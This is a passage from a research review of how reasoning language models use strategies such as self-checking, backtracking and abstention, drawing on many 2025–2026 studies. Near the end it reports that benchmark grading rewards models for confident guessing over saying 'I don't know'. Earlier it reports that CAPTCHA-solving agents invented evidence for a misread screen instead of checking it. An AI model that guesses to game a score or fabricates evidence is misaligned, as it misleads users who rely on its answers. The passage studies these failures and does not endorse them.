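Patricia Miller and her colleagues later described the opposite problem. They gave children a box with rows of small doors and asked them to remember where certain objects were, such as the animals. A drawing on each door showed what kind of object was behind it, so the best strategy was to open only the relevant doors. Some younger children did this without prompting, but it helped them remember only a little more, while it helped older children much more. Miller called this a utilization deficiency. One explanation is that a new strategy takes so much effort that little is left for memorizing.

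A strategy that doesn't help a solver may be a poor strategy for the task. To show a utilization deficiency, researchers also have to show that the same strategy helps other solvers, or the same solver later, on the same problems.

| Diagnosis | When free to choose | When required to use the strategy | What else one has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | Rarely uses it | Can't carry it out | The solver understood the instruction |
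| Production deficiency | Rarely uses it | Carries it out and does clearly better | The instruction didn't give away part of the answer |
| Utilization deficiency | Often uses it | Does little better than without it | Other solvers benefit from it on the same problems |

Suppose a model gets 40 percent of hard problems right and rarely checks its work. If its accuracy rises to 60 percent when it has to check every answer, it has a production deficiency. If it misses nearly every planted error even when required to check, it can't check this kind of work. Now suppose a second model checks 90 percent of its answers but would score the same without checking. If a third model can fix half the errors in the second model's drafts using the same kind of check, the second model has a utilization deficiency.

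### Which parts of reasoning do models use?

Li and colleagues provide the broadest survey of what models do without guidance. They looked for 28 "cognitive elements" in about 192,000 traces from 18 models. Some are strategies in this report's sense, such as verification or working backward from the goal. Others are ways of organizing knowledge, such as ordering events in time, or general properties, such as logical coherence. A language model marked the passages where the elements appeared, so the earlier cautions about judges apply.

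The models didn't seem to lack many elements. Of the 16 that reasoned in text, 13 used at least 25 of the elements with some regularity, and the other three were small models. Every element in the study's 1,346 think-aloud recordings from 236 people also appeared in models' traces on the same problems.

The larger difference between models and people was in when they used these elements. Li and colleagues scored each element from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present) and adjusted the scores for the length of the trace. They compared story problems, which have a definite answer, with case analyses, which involve several interested parties and no single right answer. Both people and models used fewer elements on the case analyses, but the verification score fell by 0.76 for models and only 0.16 for people. Self-awareness (assessing one's own knowledge and abilities) fell by 0.16 for models and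 rose by 0.12 for people. Models therefore wrote less about checking and about their own limits on the problems whose answers are harder for a reader to check.

This looks like a production deficiency, but the scores aren't enough to establish one. Checking may help less in a case analysis, because there is no equation into which a model could substitute its answer. We also can't treat the amount of checking people did as the right amount, since a language model judged only 38 percent of their answers to be at least as good as the reference answers. To find out, we would have to make the models reason differently and see whether they did better.

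### Does guidance reveal a strategy or supply part of the answer?

Li and colleagues tried this with prompts. For each type of problem, they found the sequence of elements most closely associated with correct answers. In successful traces on dilemmas, for example, the model first isolated the competing positions, then generated possible resolutions, then followed each to its consequences. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to turn each sequence into detailed instructions, which they placed before the problem. They tested 15 models on 50 problems of each of 11 types. Each model had originally solved half of its problems and failed the other half, so the test could detect harm as well as benefit.

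The five most capable models gained 9.7 percentage points on ill-structured problems (case analyses, design problems and dilemmas). Their gain on dilemmas alone was 18.8 points. The five weakest models lost an average of 3.6 points across all problem types. Averaged over all models and types, the gain was only 0.9 points, all of it from dilemmas, since the average change on the other ten types was zero. The first version of the paper reported gains of up to 60 percent, but these were relative to the starting score, so a rise from 25 to 40 percent would count as a gain of 60 percent rather than 15 percentage points.

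Li and colleagues conclude that capable models possess the elements that predict success but don't use them spontaneously, which would be a production deficiency. Their evidence is weakest on dilemmas, where the gain from prompting was largest, because the prompt comes close to listing what a good answer should contain. In 1,215 words, it tells the model to identify the affected parties, the hard constraints and any irreversible consequences, and to separate real conflicts from apparent ones.

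Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote the reference answers for open-ended problems, and another language model graded the responses against them. Suppose Claude's reference answer to a medical dilemma discusses the patient's family, and Claude's instructions tell the model to consider everyone affected. An answer written with those instructions will probably mention the family and score higher, even if the reasoning behind it is no better.

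A comparison prompt would help, such as the same instructions in scrambled order or the instructions for a different type of problem. If the scrambled version helped as much, the gain would come from the list of things to consider and not from the order of reasoning. Reference answers written by people would remove the other worry. Labeling the guided traces would also help show whether the models that improved had followed the instructions.

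The losses among weaker models also have more than one possible explanation. Li and colleagues suggest that following a multi-phase plan while solving the problem is itself demanding, which is similar to the explanation for Miller's results. But these models may have been unable to carry out the steps, or any long prompt may have distracted them.

A smaller experiment, based on Flavell's later theory of how people monitor their own thinking, has a similar weakness. In *Before you ‹think›, monitor* (Oh, 2025), a small Llama model rated the difficulty of each school mathematics problem, picked one of 20 strategies, solved the problem and scored its own work. It got 75.4 percent of 659 problems right, compared with 68.4 and 67.1 percent for two methods that check or revise answers without assessing the problem first. But GPT-4 had compiled the 20 strategies from problems in the same benchmark,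 so the small model received information about which methods such problems need as well as a routine for choosing among them.

In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, opening the trace with "Okay" made small models do much better on sums in an unfamiliar number system. The word contains no information about number systems, so the models must already have been able to do what they rarely did unprompted. This is stronger evidence of a production deficiency than a gain from a 1,215-word prompt, which could give away more about how to do the task, but it comes from weaker models and a narrow task.

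### A base model with borrowed timing

If trained models have strategies that they underuse, base models may have even more. Venhoff and colleagues tested whether a base model could reason like its trained counterpart if it received help with when to do what. The method has three steps:

1. They averaged a trained model's activations over each sentence of its traces. A sparse autoencoder with very few features then sorted the sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
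2. They ran the trained model's traces through the base model and found the points where the two predicted different next tokens. For each category, they learned a direction in the base model's activations that made the trained model's token more likely at those points. A small network learned how strongly to steer.
3. They combined the two models into a hybrid. The base model writes the solution. Wherever the trained model would write a different token, its activations determine the category, and the matching direction steers the base model.

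The measure of success is the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid closes:

gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (trained − base)

The table shows results on MATH500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems. The first four models, from the Open-Reasoner-Zero family, were trained with reinforcement learning alone. The last was trained by distillation, learning to imitate traces written by another model, DeepSeek's R1. Sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

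| Trained model | Base accuracy | Hybrid accuracy | Trained accuracy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, 0.5 billion | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% |
| Reinforcement learning, 1.5 billion | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning, 7 billion | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| Reinforcement learning, 32 billion | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Distillation, 32 billion | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

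On three sets of math problems, the hybrids recovered about 76 percent of the gap for the four models trained by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report an average of 11 percent for distilled models, but that appears to include a model trained both ways. The four models trained only by distillation average 8.5 percent. Venhoff and colleagues infer that, in the models they studied, reinforcement learning mainly taught when to use existing behaviors, while distillation taught new ones.

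Steering worked well only when the category, direction and timing were not random. The researchers tested this on the hybrids for two of the reinforcement-learning models, with 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, which had each recovered about 77 percent of the gap on two of the problem sets. Picking the category at random cut recovery to between 20 and 28 percent. Replacing the learned directions with random ones made the hybrids perform worse than the base models. Steering at random points made the smaller hybrid worse than its base model and cut the larger one's recovery to 28 percent. The full hybrids steered only about 5 to 12 percent of tokens, so the base models generated most of the text without steering.

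But the average of 76 percent combines different results for small and large models. On the two harder problem sets, the hybrids recovered about 93 percent of the gap for the two smaller models and 52 percent for the two larger ones. The 32-billion-parameter hybrid scored 14 points below its trained counterpart on MATH500. Reinforcement learning may have taught the larger models something besides timing, or 5 to 15 directions may be too few to capture everything a larger model does.

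The help with timing may also include help with the mathematics. The signal comes from the trained model, which processes the same text as the base model and often continues it better. If the base model is about to write that 7 × 8 is 54 and the trained model would write 56, the two disagree exactly where the mistake is, so the signal reveals the location of an error as well as a good time to check. The test with random points shows that the timing matters, but it can't show how much of the benefit comes from knowing where the errors are.

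Researchers could test this by training a classifier to choose the moments and categories using only the base model's activations. If this hybrid recovered nearly as much of the gap, the base model would already contain most of the information about when to use each behavior. If it recovered much less, the trained model's signal would probably include some ability to solve the problems.

The low figures for distillation are also ambiguous. The distilled models may have learned new behaviors, or the method may have failed to find the right directions, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge. Recovery was higher for the larger distilled models, perhaps because larger base models already have more of the behaviors that distillation trains them to imitate.

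Even a perfect hybrid wouldn't show whether a base model is good at checking, because the result combines all the categories. A hybrid could recover most of the gap through better planning and calculation even if its checks found no errors. Testing the base model's checking would require steering only that category and planting errors for the model to find.

### What a model needs before training

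Reinforcement learning can't strengthen a strategy that never appears in a model's attempts, because that strategy is never rewarded. Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues studied this limit in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025). They trained two small models of similar size, one Qwen and one Llama, to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. After the same training, the Qwen model solved about 60 percent of the puzzles and the Llama model about 30 percent.

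Gandhi and colleagues traced the difference to four behaviors that the Qwen model already showed more often: verifying answers, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backward from the goal. They then briefly trained the Llama model on examples of these behaviors and repeated the reinforcement learning. This time it did about as well as the Qwen model.

Examples that showed the behaviors but reached wrong answers worked about as well as correct ones, so the benefit didn't come from seeing correct solutions. Examples with meaningless filler of the same length didn't work, so longer responses alone weren't enough. The guidance experiment by Li and colleagues lacked a control like the filler.

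The Llama model's problem resembles a production deficiency, because a little instruction was enough to get it to use the behaviors. But instruction through examples changes the model itself, unlike a prompt, so it could have taught the model new behaviors rather than brought out ones it already had. The distinction mattered little for the later training, which only needed the behaviors to appear often enough for rewards to strengthen them.

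### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether such training ever gives a model an ability that its base model lacked. In the most common test, both models attempt each problem many times, and a problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds.

Suppose a base model has a 2 percent chance of solving any problem in a test on each attempt, while the trained model always solves 70 percent of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 70 percent and the base model about 2 percent. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model still solves 70 percent, but the base model solves 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or more than 99 percent.

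Yang Yue and colleagues found a less extreme version of this pattern in 2025. Models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems with one or a few attempts, but their base models solved more when both had hundreds. This suggests that training makes good solutions more likely without adding new ones. It may even make some solutions so rare that they disappear. The hybrids built by Venhoff and colleagues support the first claim for small models and, to a lesser extent, for larger ones. They also cite work in which a very small change to a model's parameters recovered 73 to 90 percent of its reasoning performance, which suggests that much of the ability was already there.

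But counting correct answers over many attempts can overstate what a base model can do. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would get the right answer at least once in 256 attempts on 23 percent of problems. To show that a base model can solve a problem, researchers have to check that at least one of its correct answers follows from valid reasoning.

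Other evidence suggests that training can produce new abilities. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported that after unusually long reinforcement learning, a model could solve some kinds of problem that its base model failed on however many attempts it had. In the 2026 experiment with an artificial grammar, training eventually favored steps that combined several rules. Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition. If a model could already apply each rule but almost never combined them, the combination could be called either a new strategy or a better use of old ones.

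The results conflict partly because the studies trained different models for different lengths of time on different tasks. Short training on familiar mathematics gives a model little chance to develop anything new, while new combinations are more likely to appear and earn rewards during long training on tasks that the base model can almost do. The evidence for amplification is therefore strongest for short training, which is easiest to study, and we can infer less from it about the much longer training of the most capable models.

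For those models, the test with many attempts stops being informative. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 OpenAI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, as an example of what language models can now do. A base model might in principle write the same proof once in 10^30 attempts, but nobody could run enough attempts to find out, and a developer couldn't use an ability that rare.

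A more practical test for verification is to require the model to check its work, before and after training, and count how many planted errors it repairs. Suppose the base model repairs 60 of 100 errors when required to check but almost never checks by choice, while the trained model also repairs 60 when required but chooses to check whenever an answer is likely to be wrong. Training has then changed only when the model chooses to check. If required checks instead repair 10 errors before training and 60 after, the model has become better at checking, whether or not the base model might have found the other errors in a million attempts.

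## Do reasoning models check their work where it helps?

Reasoning models often check their work without being told to. Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that most of these checks confirm an answer the model already had. The checks seldom change a right answer to a wrong one, but they miss many wrong answers. It is less clear whether models check their work where it helps, partly because researchers have counted different things as a check.

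### What counts as a check?

Suppose a model solves 3x + 7 = 22 and gets x = 5. The table lists what it might do next and a possible label for each action.

| Kind of check | What the model does | What to look for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading | Goes back over its steps and approves them | A comment on an earlier line, with no new calculation | Anything that looked right the first time |
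| Recomputing | Subtracts 7 and divides by 3 again | The same operation on the same numbers | A wrong method |
| Using another route | Divides everything by 3 first | A different method and a comparison of results | A misread question |
| Substitution | Works out that 3 × 5 + 7 = 22 | The answer put back into the original conditions | Further solutions |
| Test or tool | Runs a program | A command and its output in a log | Whatever the test doesn't cover |
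| Empty announcement | Writes "let me verify" and repeats 5 | No calculation, comparison or test afterward | Everything |

*When Tools Lie* (2026) shows why the kind of check matters. The agents in the study used a mathematics tool that sometimes returned false results. One agent asked for the value of 2x² − 2 at x = 3 and received 88/5. It calculated that the answer should be 16, repeated the request and received 16. Another agent asked for the solutions of x² − 11x + 24 = 0 and received only 8. Substituting 8 into the equation would not have revealed the error, because 8 is a solution. The agent instead factored the equation and found the missing solution, 3.

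More specific checks may also catch slightly more errors. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models that reread their whole answer caught 55 percent of errors. When they first wrote questions to test the answer, they caught 59 percent without raising more false alarms.

How often a model says it will check its work is a poor guide to what it does. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) compared two versions of a model on the 2024 AIME competition. The two versions wrote phrases like "let me verify" about equally often, but one wrote "I was wrong" 88 times and the other 60.

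A model can also reach the right answer after a mistake without any visible check. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted errors in the traces of DeepSeek's R1 models on school mathematics problems. In 55 to 78 percent of cases, the final answer was right although the error was still in the trace. The models explicitly corrected the error in fewer than 6 percent of cases. They may have solved the problem again while writing the answer, or remembered the answer, since the problems are public.

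A change of approach also needs its own label. *Self-Verification Dilemma* separates rechecks, which test an existing result, from rethinks, which try a new way of solving the problem. In traces from Qwen3-8B, rechecks made up about 40 to 58 percent of reflective steps.

### How often do checks repair or spoil an answer?

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. Another language model marked every line that stated a possible final answer, and the researchers counted the text between two such lines as one reflection. More than 90 percent of reflections left the answer unchanged, right or wrong. In most cases, fewer than 2 percent of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. The reasoning after the first answer made up 17 to 48 percent of the tokens and raised accuracy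 by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

These figures make checking look weaker than it is, because most first answers were already right. On MATH500, the easiest of the five sets, Qwen3-8B got 92.2 percent of its first answers right and 97.4 percent of its final ones, so the later reasoning removed two-thirds of the errors. Some of these corrections may be labeling errors, though. Human reviewers judged about 6 percent of a sample of the marked answers faulty, and if the labeling model mistakes an intermediate number for a first answer, the real answer will look like a correction.

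The rule for when a check helps uses two rates: d, the chance that a check corrects a wrong draft, and f, the chance that it makes a right draft wrong. Neither rate depends on how many drafts were right to begin with.

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, measured something close to f. They chose 379 points at which a small DeepSeek model had already reached the right answer, without regard to how the traces ended, and let the model continue four times from each point. It lost the right answer 3.6 percent of the time. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) also found traces in which a model reached a right answer and later abandoned it.

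The losses came from a few problems. At 348 of the 379 points, all four continuations kept the right answer. At the 12 points where the original trace had ended with a wrong answer, new continuations kept the right answer only 48 percent of the time. So f is about 2 percent on most problems and about 50 percent on a few, and the average doesn't describe either group well.

The same model recovered well from a planted error. At 90 of the points, the researchers inserted a one-line false correction that gave a wrong answer. The model was right 32 percent of the time when it had to answer immediately, but 94 percent when it could keep reasoning, about as often as without the correction. However, it had already worked out the right answer before the insertion, which makes recovery easier.

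Estimates of d are lower when the model's own answer is wrong. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on reasoning traces and found that the next reflection corrected a wrong answer 4 to 6 percent of the time. If each reflection had an independent 5 percent chance of success, five would correct 23 percent of wrong answers.

Two studies of models not specially trained for long reasoning allow rough estimates of both rates. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions, judge each answer and then answer again. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) had two small Qwen models retry mathematics problems. Retrying every problem lowered the Qwen models' accuracy by three points, while retrying only the problems they had got wrong raised it by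 one.

The table shows the rates calculated from these figures. It also includes rates for the agents in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, which found 61 percent of their wrong solutions and repaired 49 percent of the ones they found. The last column gives f / (d + f). If a check takes no compute, it raises accuracy when the chance of error is above this value.

| Models and task | What follows the draft | d | f | Chance of error needed |
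|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten agents, command-line tasks | Tests and repairs | 0.30 | At most 0.10 | At most 24% |
| Gemma 3 27B, trivia | A verdict and a second answer | 0.15 to 0.20 | At most 0.015 | At most 7% |
| Two small Qwen models, mathematics | One retry | About 0.03 | About 0.06 | 63% to 73% |

The estimates for the Qwen models are especially uncertain because they rest on small changes in accuracy. For the agents, f is an upper limit, because an agent can raise a false alarm about a right solution and still leave it intact. But the differences are large enough to explain why studies disagree about whether checking helps. If a third of first answers were wrong, checking everything would raise accuracy for the agents and lower it for the Qwen models. The agents also have the advantage that running a test gives them new information.

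### Do models check more when they are likely to be wrong?

The first studies of overthinking, in 2024, found that reasoning models used many tokens on simple problems for little benefit. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, repeats this finding and adds that models reason too little on complex problems. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) gives a typical example, in which R1 was asked how many bolts of fiber a robe takes in total if it takes 2 bolts of blue and half that much white. R1 quickly reached 3, then repeatedly reconsidered what "half that much" might refer to. On school problems like this, it wrote 1,388 tokens on average, and nearly halving that had little effect on its accuracy.

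Whether models check more on easy problems depends on how one measures checking. These are Kang and colleagues' results for the model DeepSeek-R1-0528:

| | MATH500 (easier) | AIME 2025 (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 95.2% | 85.8% |
| Possible answers stated per trace | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| Tokens before the first answer | 2,241 | 11,823 |
| Tokens after the first answer | 2,194 | 3,558 |

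The model returned to its answer more often on the easier problems. But on the harder ones, it wrote about 60 percent more after its first answer, and each reflection was more than four times as long. Six of the eight models stated more answers per trace on MATH500 than on AIME problems, and two stated fewer.

A more informative measure is how much the extra reasoning improved accuracy. Kang and colleagues also tried stopping Qwen3-8B as soon as a detector found its first answer. This shortened traces by 2,843 tokens on MATH500 and 5,334 on AIME 2025, and lowered accuracy from 97.4 to 94.4 percent and from 70.8 to 65.0 percent, respectively. The reasoning after the first answer therefore raised accuracy by about one percentage point per thousand tokens on both sets. This is an average, so the last few hundred tokens may have achieved nothing. But there is no sign here that the model wasted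 more of its effort on MATH500, the easier set.

Some researchers argue that long reasoning makes answers worse. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, made two models reason for a fixed number of tokens, adding "Wait" whenever a model was about to stop early. Accuracy peaked at about 1,500 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones. But this method pushes a model past the point where it would have stopped, so it doesn't show how much models overthink when left alone.

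*When More Thinking Hurts* also reports that beyond 7,000 tokens, models spoil more answers than they repair. The counts behind this claim can't be right as described, because each is supposed to include every change from a given length onward. The counts should therefore shrink as the starting length increases, but the number of spoiled answers rises from 31 to 83.

Accuracy falls with length among traces that run long naturally, but Zhou, Rong and Lin show that this can happen without any answer getting worse. Suppose ten traces are still running after 2,000 tokens, and seven of them have the right answer. If four of those seven then finish, three of the remaining six have the right answer. Accuracy among the running traces has dropped from 70 to 50 percent, although no answer has changed. Even if the model then corrects one of the wrong answers, accuracy rises only to 67 percent.

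Zhou, Rong and Lin separated the effect of longer reasoning from the effect of which traces finish early in six small reasoning models. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, the accuracy of traces that were still running rose by 8.5 points in one DeepSeek model and by 20 points in a larger one. Overall accuracy among unfinished traces fell only because the traces that finished early, and so left this group, were more often right. Overthinking mainly wastes computation in these models. A rule that stopped every trace at its best moment would have saved 39 percent of the tokens but raised the two models' accuracy by only 1.8 and 2.5 points.

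Difficulty only roughly predicts whether a particular draft is wrong. *Know When to Stop* (2026) found that wrong traces contained more repeated calculations than right traces of similar length. A model that recalculates more when its answer is wrong is checking where checks are needed, even if they don't fix the error. The paper instead treats the repetition as a symptom of overthinking.

Other evidence suggests that models could better choose when to change approach. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) searched more than a million traces for changes of approach partway through. Such changes were rare and seldom improved accuracy. But accuracy reliably improved when the researchers triggered them at points where the model was highly uncertain.

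### Do models act on internal signs of an error?

To choose which drafts to check, a model needs some indication of which ones are wrong. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether an intermediate answer was correct. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where guessing would give 0.5. Most probes had an AUROC above 0.7 on the kind of problem they were trained on, and one had an AUROC above 0.9 on AIME problems.

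Stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident enough saved up to 24 percent of the tokens without lowering accuracy. The models had information about when to stop but kept going, which is a failure of strategy selection. This failure may be hard to avoid, because the probe was trained to read the signal using thousands of answers labeled right or wrong, and the models may never have been trained to read it.

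An unused signal doesn't always mean that a model selects badly. Yuan and colleagues trained a probe that reached an AUROC of 0.95 on one of their small Qwen models, but that model gained just one point when it retried only the problems it had got wrong. Knowing which answers were wrong would have helped it very little, because its main weakness was in repairing them. Steering along the direction the probe had found raised accuracy by four points at most, and sometimes lowered it.

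A probe may also detect hard problems instead of wrong answers. Yuan and colleagues tested this by comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem. The probe still gave wrong attempts higher error scores in several ordinary models, but not in the one reasoning model they tested, although only 14 problems had both right and wrong attempts in that model.

Some of what a probe detects is also visible in the text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied a model that runs each token through the same layers several times. A probe on the model's activations during the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.76. A simple classifier given the question and the text of the same 48 tokens reached 0.64. The activations therefore held more information than this classifier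 could find in the text, but a better classifier might have found more.

Gemma acted on some of its internal information. In the trivia experiment, it changed 97 percent of the wrong answers it had judged wrong, compared with 27 percent of the wrong answers it had approved. Its main fault was approving too many wrong answers (68 percent, compared with 98 percent of right ones). Kumaran and colleagues also found that its activations predicted slightly better than chance which attempts to correct a wrong answer would succeed, while its stated confidence did not. A model that used the information in its activations could skip checks unlikely to lead to a correction.

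### How training changes the amount of checking

The format of training problems can affect how much a model checks. In *The CoT Encyclopedia*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train copies of a DeepSeek model on 100,000 mathematics problems. One copy had to produce its own answers, while another chose among five options. The researchers also compared multiple-choice mathematics with multiple-choice general-knowledge questions to see whether the subject mattered.

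Changing the format of the training data shifted the models' reasoning strategies by effect sizes of up to 1.5 (0.8 counts as large), while changing its subject shifted them by less than 0.2. The model trained without answer options followed one line of reasoning at length and verified it often, while the model trained with options wrote shorter responses and considered several approaches early on. The model trained without options wrote "wait" 8.76 times per answer, compared with 1.89 times for the other, though word counts are a weak measure of checking.

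One possible explanation is that answer options act as a check. If a model makes a mistake and gets a number that isn't among the five, the mismatch reveals the error without further checking. Learning to check then adds less to the model's reward, so the model may check too little on problems without options. Guessing could also explain the difference, because a random choice among five options earns the full reward a fifth of the time. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

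Training on more checks doesn't necessarily make a model better at correcting itself. Kang and colleagues cut similar reasoning traces at different points, from the first possible answer to the sixth, and fine-tuned models on each version. Models trained on the longest version wrote 5,636 more tokens of reflection per trace than those trained on the shortest. They also scored about four points higher, but nearly all of the gain came from better first answers. In another test, raising the share of training problems with a successful correction from none to all didn't make the models fix wrong answers more often.

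Training a model to judge answers may work better. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that after such training, even small models verified their own solutions much more accurately and learned to find and correct errors while reasoning.

### Checks that leave a record

Agents that can run commands or look things up provide clearer evidence, because their checks take visible time and leave a record outside the trace. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* describes an agent that wrote a script to wait until a database was ready. When the agent tested the script with an address that included a port number, the script mistook part of the address for the database's name. The test and the error it exposed are in the log.

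The ten agents attempted 89 tasks. Language models identified when an agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the official test. This showed whether the solution was right before the agent checked it, which can't be determined from a trace alone.

The agents checked almost every solution, and they had good reason to. The published averages are consistent with 31 of every 100 first solutions being right. The agents' own checks would then catch 42 of the 69 wrong solutions and miss 27, and would pass 28 of the 31 right ones, so a solution that passes is right only about half the time. In the 27 missed cases, the check was too weak to expose the error, so the agent is likely to stop too early.

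Accuracy rose by an average of 25 points between the first complete solution and the final one. The agents differed most in how well they repaired the errors they found, with success rates from 24 to 76 percent. All ten ran in the same software, which may have encouraged them to check their work, so other agents may check less consistently.

Agents may not check the evidence even when they easily could. *TuringSpace* (2026) gave agents interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. In the failures it examined, the model formed a wrong belief in its first steps, for example by misreading the screen, and more than four-fifths of its reasoning built on that belief. Models often invented evidence for the belief instead of checking the screenshot, especially when they reasoned for longer.

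Agents can learn to check better from examples that begin with their own mistakes. In the study of the ten agents, weaker models also produced solutions that a stronger model then checked and repaired. The weaker models trained only on the stronger model's part. This raised their success on the command-line tasks by 10 to 17 points, compared with 1 to 9 points for training on the stronger model's complete attempts. Of the average gain of 12.7 points, 7.2 came from what the models did after their first complete solution and 5.5 from better first solutions.

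## Do reasoning models express doubt when they should?

When a model's checks miss a wrong answer, a user can still avoid relying on it if the model warns that it may be wrong or declines to answer. Reasoning models express much more doubt in their traces than ordinary language models do, but several studies find them worse at declining questions that have no answer.

### Four ways to express doubt

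Suppose a user asks when an obscure composer was born, and the model's best guess is 1874.

| Kind of hedge | Example | Does the user see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt voiced in the trace | "Hmm, it could also be 1878" | Only if the developer shows the trace and the user reads it |
| Doubt stated in the answer | "Probably 1874, but look it up" | Yes |
| Numerical confidence | "1874 (60 percent sure)" | Only if the model includes it in the answer |
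| Declining to answer, or abstention | "I don't know" | Yes |

A model may write in its trace that it is guessing and then answer "1874" without telling the user that it guessed. A study of traces would record doubt that never reached the user.

Studies also differ in what they count as declining to answer. *TRAPSBench* (2026), which tests models on videos, tells its judge to count "I'm not entirely sure, but it appears to go left" as an answer. The judge in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) may count a reply with enough caveats as an abstention. A model that attached strong caveats to every answer could therefore have an abstention rate near zero in the first study and near 100 percent in the second. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), a language-model judge found abstentions in 20 percent of one reasoning model's replies, while a rule that looked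 for an explicit statement in the first sentence found them in 1 percent.

### When should a model decline to answer?

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points, and declining scores 0. If p is the chance that the answer is right, answering scores on average

p − k(1 − p)

This is better than declining when

p > k / (1 + k)

If k is 3, the model should answer only when it has more than a 75 percent chance of being right. The threshold is 50 percent if k is 1 and 90 percent if k is 9. If errors carry no penalty, the model should always answer.

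The threshold also shows why a check can be useful even if it doesn't change the answer. Suppose k is 3 and a draft has a 65 percent chance of being right. The model should then decline. If a successful check raises that chance to 85 percent, the model should answer.

### Why grading teaches models to guess

Most tests of language models don't penalize errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is why models keep stating falsehoods confidently. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

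In an invented example, a model has a 90 percent chance of answering each of 40 questions correctly and a 30 percent chance on each of 60 others. If it answers everything, it gets 54 right and 46 wrong on average. If it declines the 60 harder questions, it gets 36 right and 4 wrong. Its accuracy over all 100 questions is therefore higher when it guesses, at 54 percent rather than 36 percent. But if each correct answer earns 1 point and each error loses 3, guessing scores −84 and declining scores 24.

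Developers use benchmark scores to choose training data and methods, so they can end up choosing a method that makes a model guess over one that makes it say "I don't know."

A follow-up in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the others.

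| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| Declined | 2.6% | 63.2% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 20.6 | 16.0 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 1 | −56.2 | −4.8 |

By accuracy, o4-mini is the better model, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers.

The researchers also told both models to always answer. GPT-5-mini then declined only 1.5 percent of questions, and its accuracy rose to 21.8 percent, above o4-mini's 20.2 percent. This amounts to two of the three conditions in a choice/no-choice study of hedging, because declining was first optional and then forbidden. GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more questions per 100 and got about 6 more right. If its other answers stayed the same, it was right on only about 9 percent of the questions it had previously declined, compared with 43 percent of those it had chosen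 to answer. It had therefore mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. But answering with 43 percent accuracy would still lose points on average if a wrong answer lost as many points as a right answer gained.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can guess in an exam and be careful elsewhere. They tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four declined more questions as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, each model scored lower than it would have by declining every question.

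It helped to have the model answer each question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. With a stated penalty of 1, this raised GPT-5's score from 18 to 30 points per 100 questions. When the prompt didn't mention scoring, it lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49 to 42 percent, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method.

The argument proves that guessing is the best policy under right-or-wrong grading. It doesn't measure how much of current models' guessing comes from such grading, and GPT-5-mini shows that a developer can produce a model that often declines to answer anyway. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a penalty and that their scoring has no category for an answer such as "I would guess 1874".

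### More doubt in the trace

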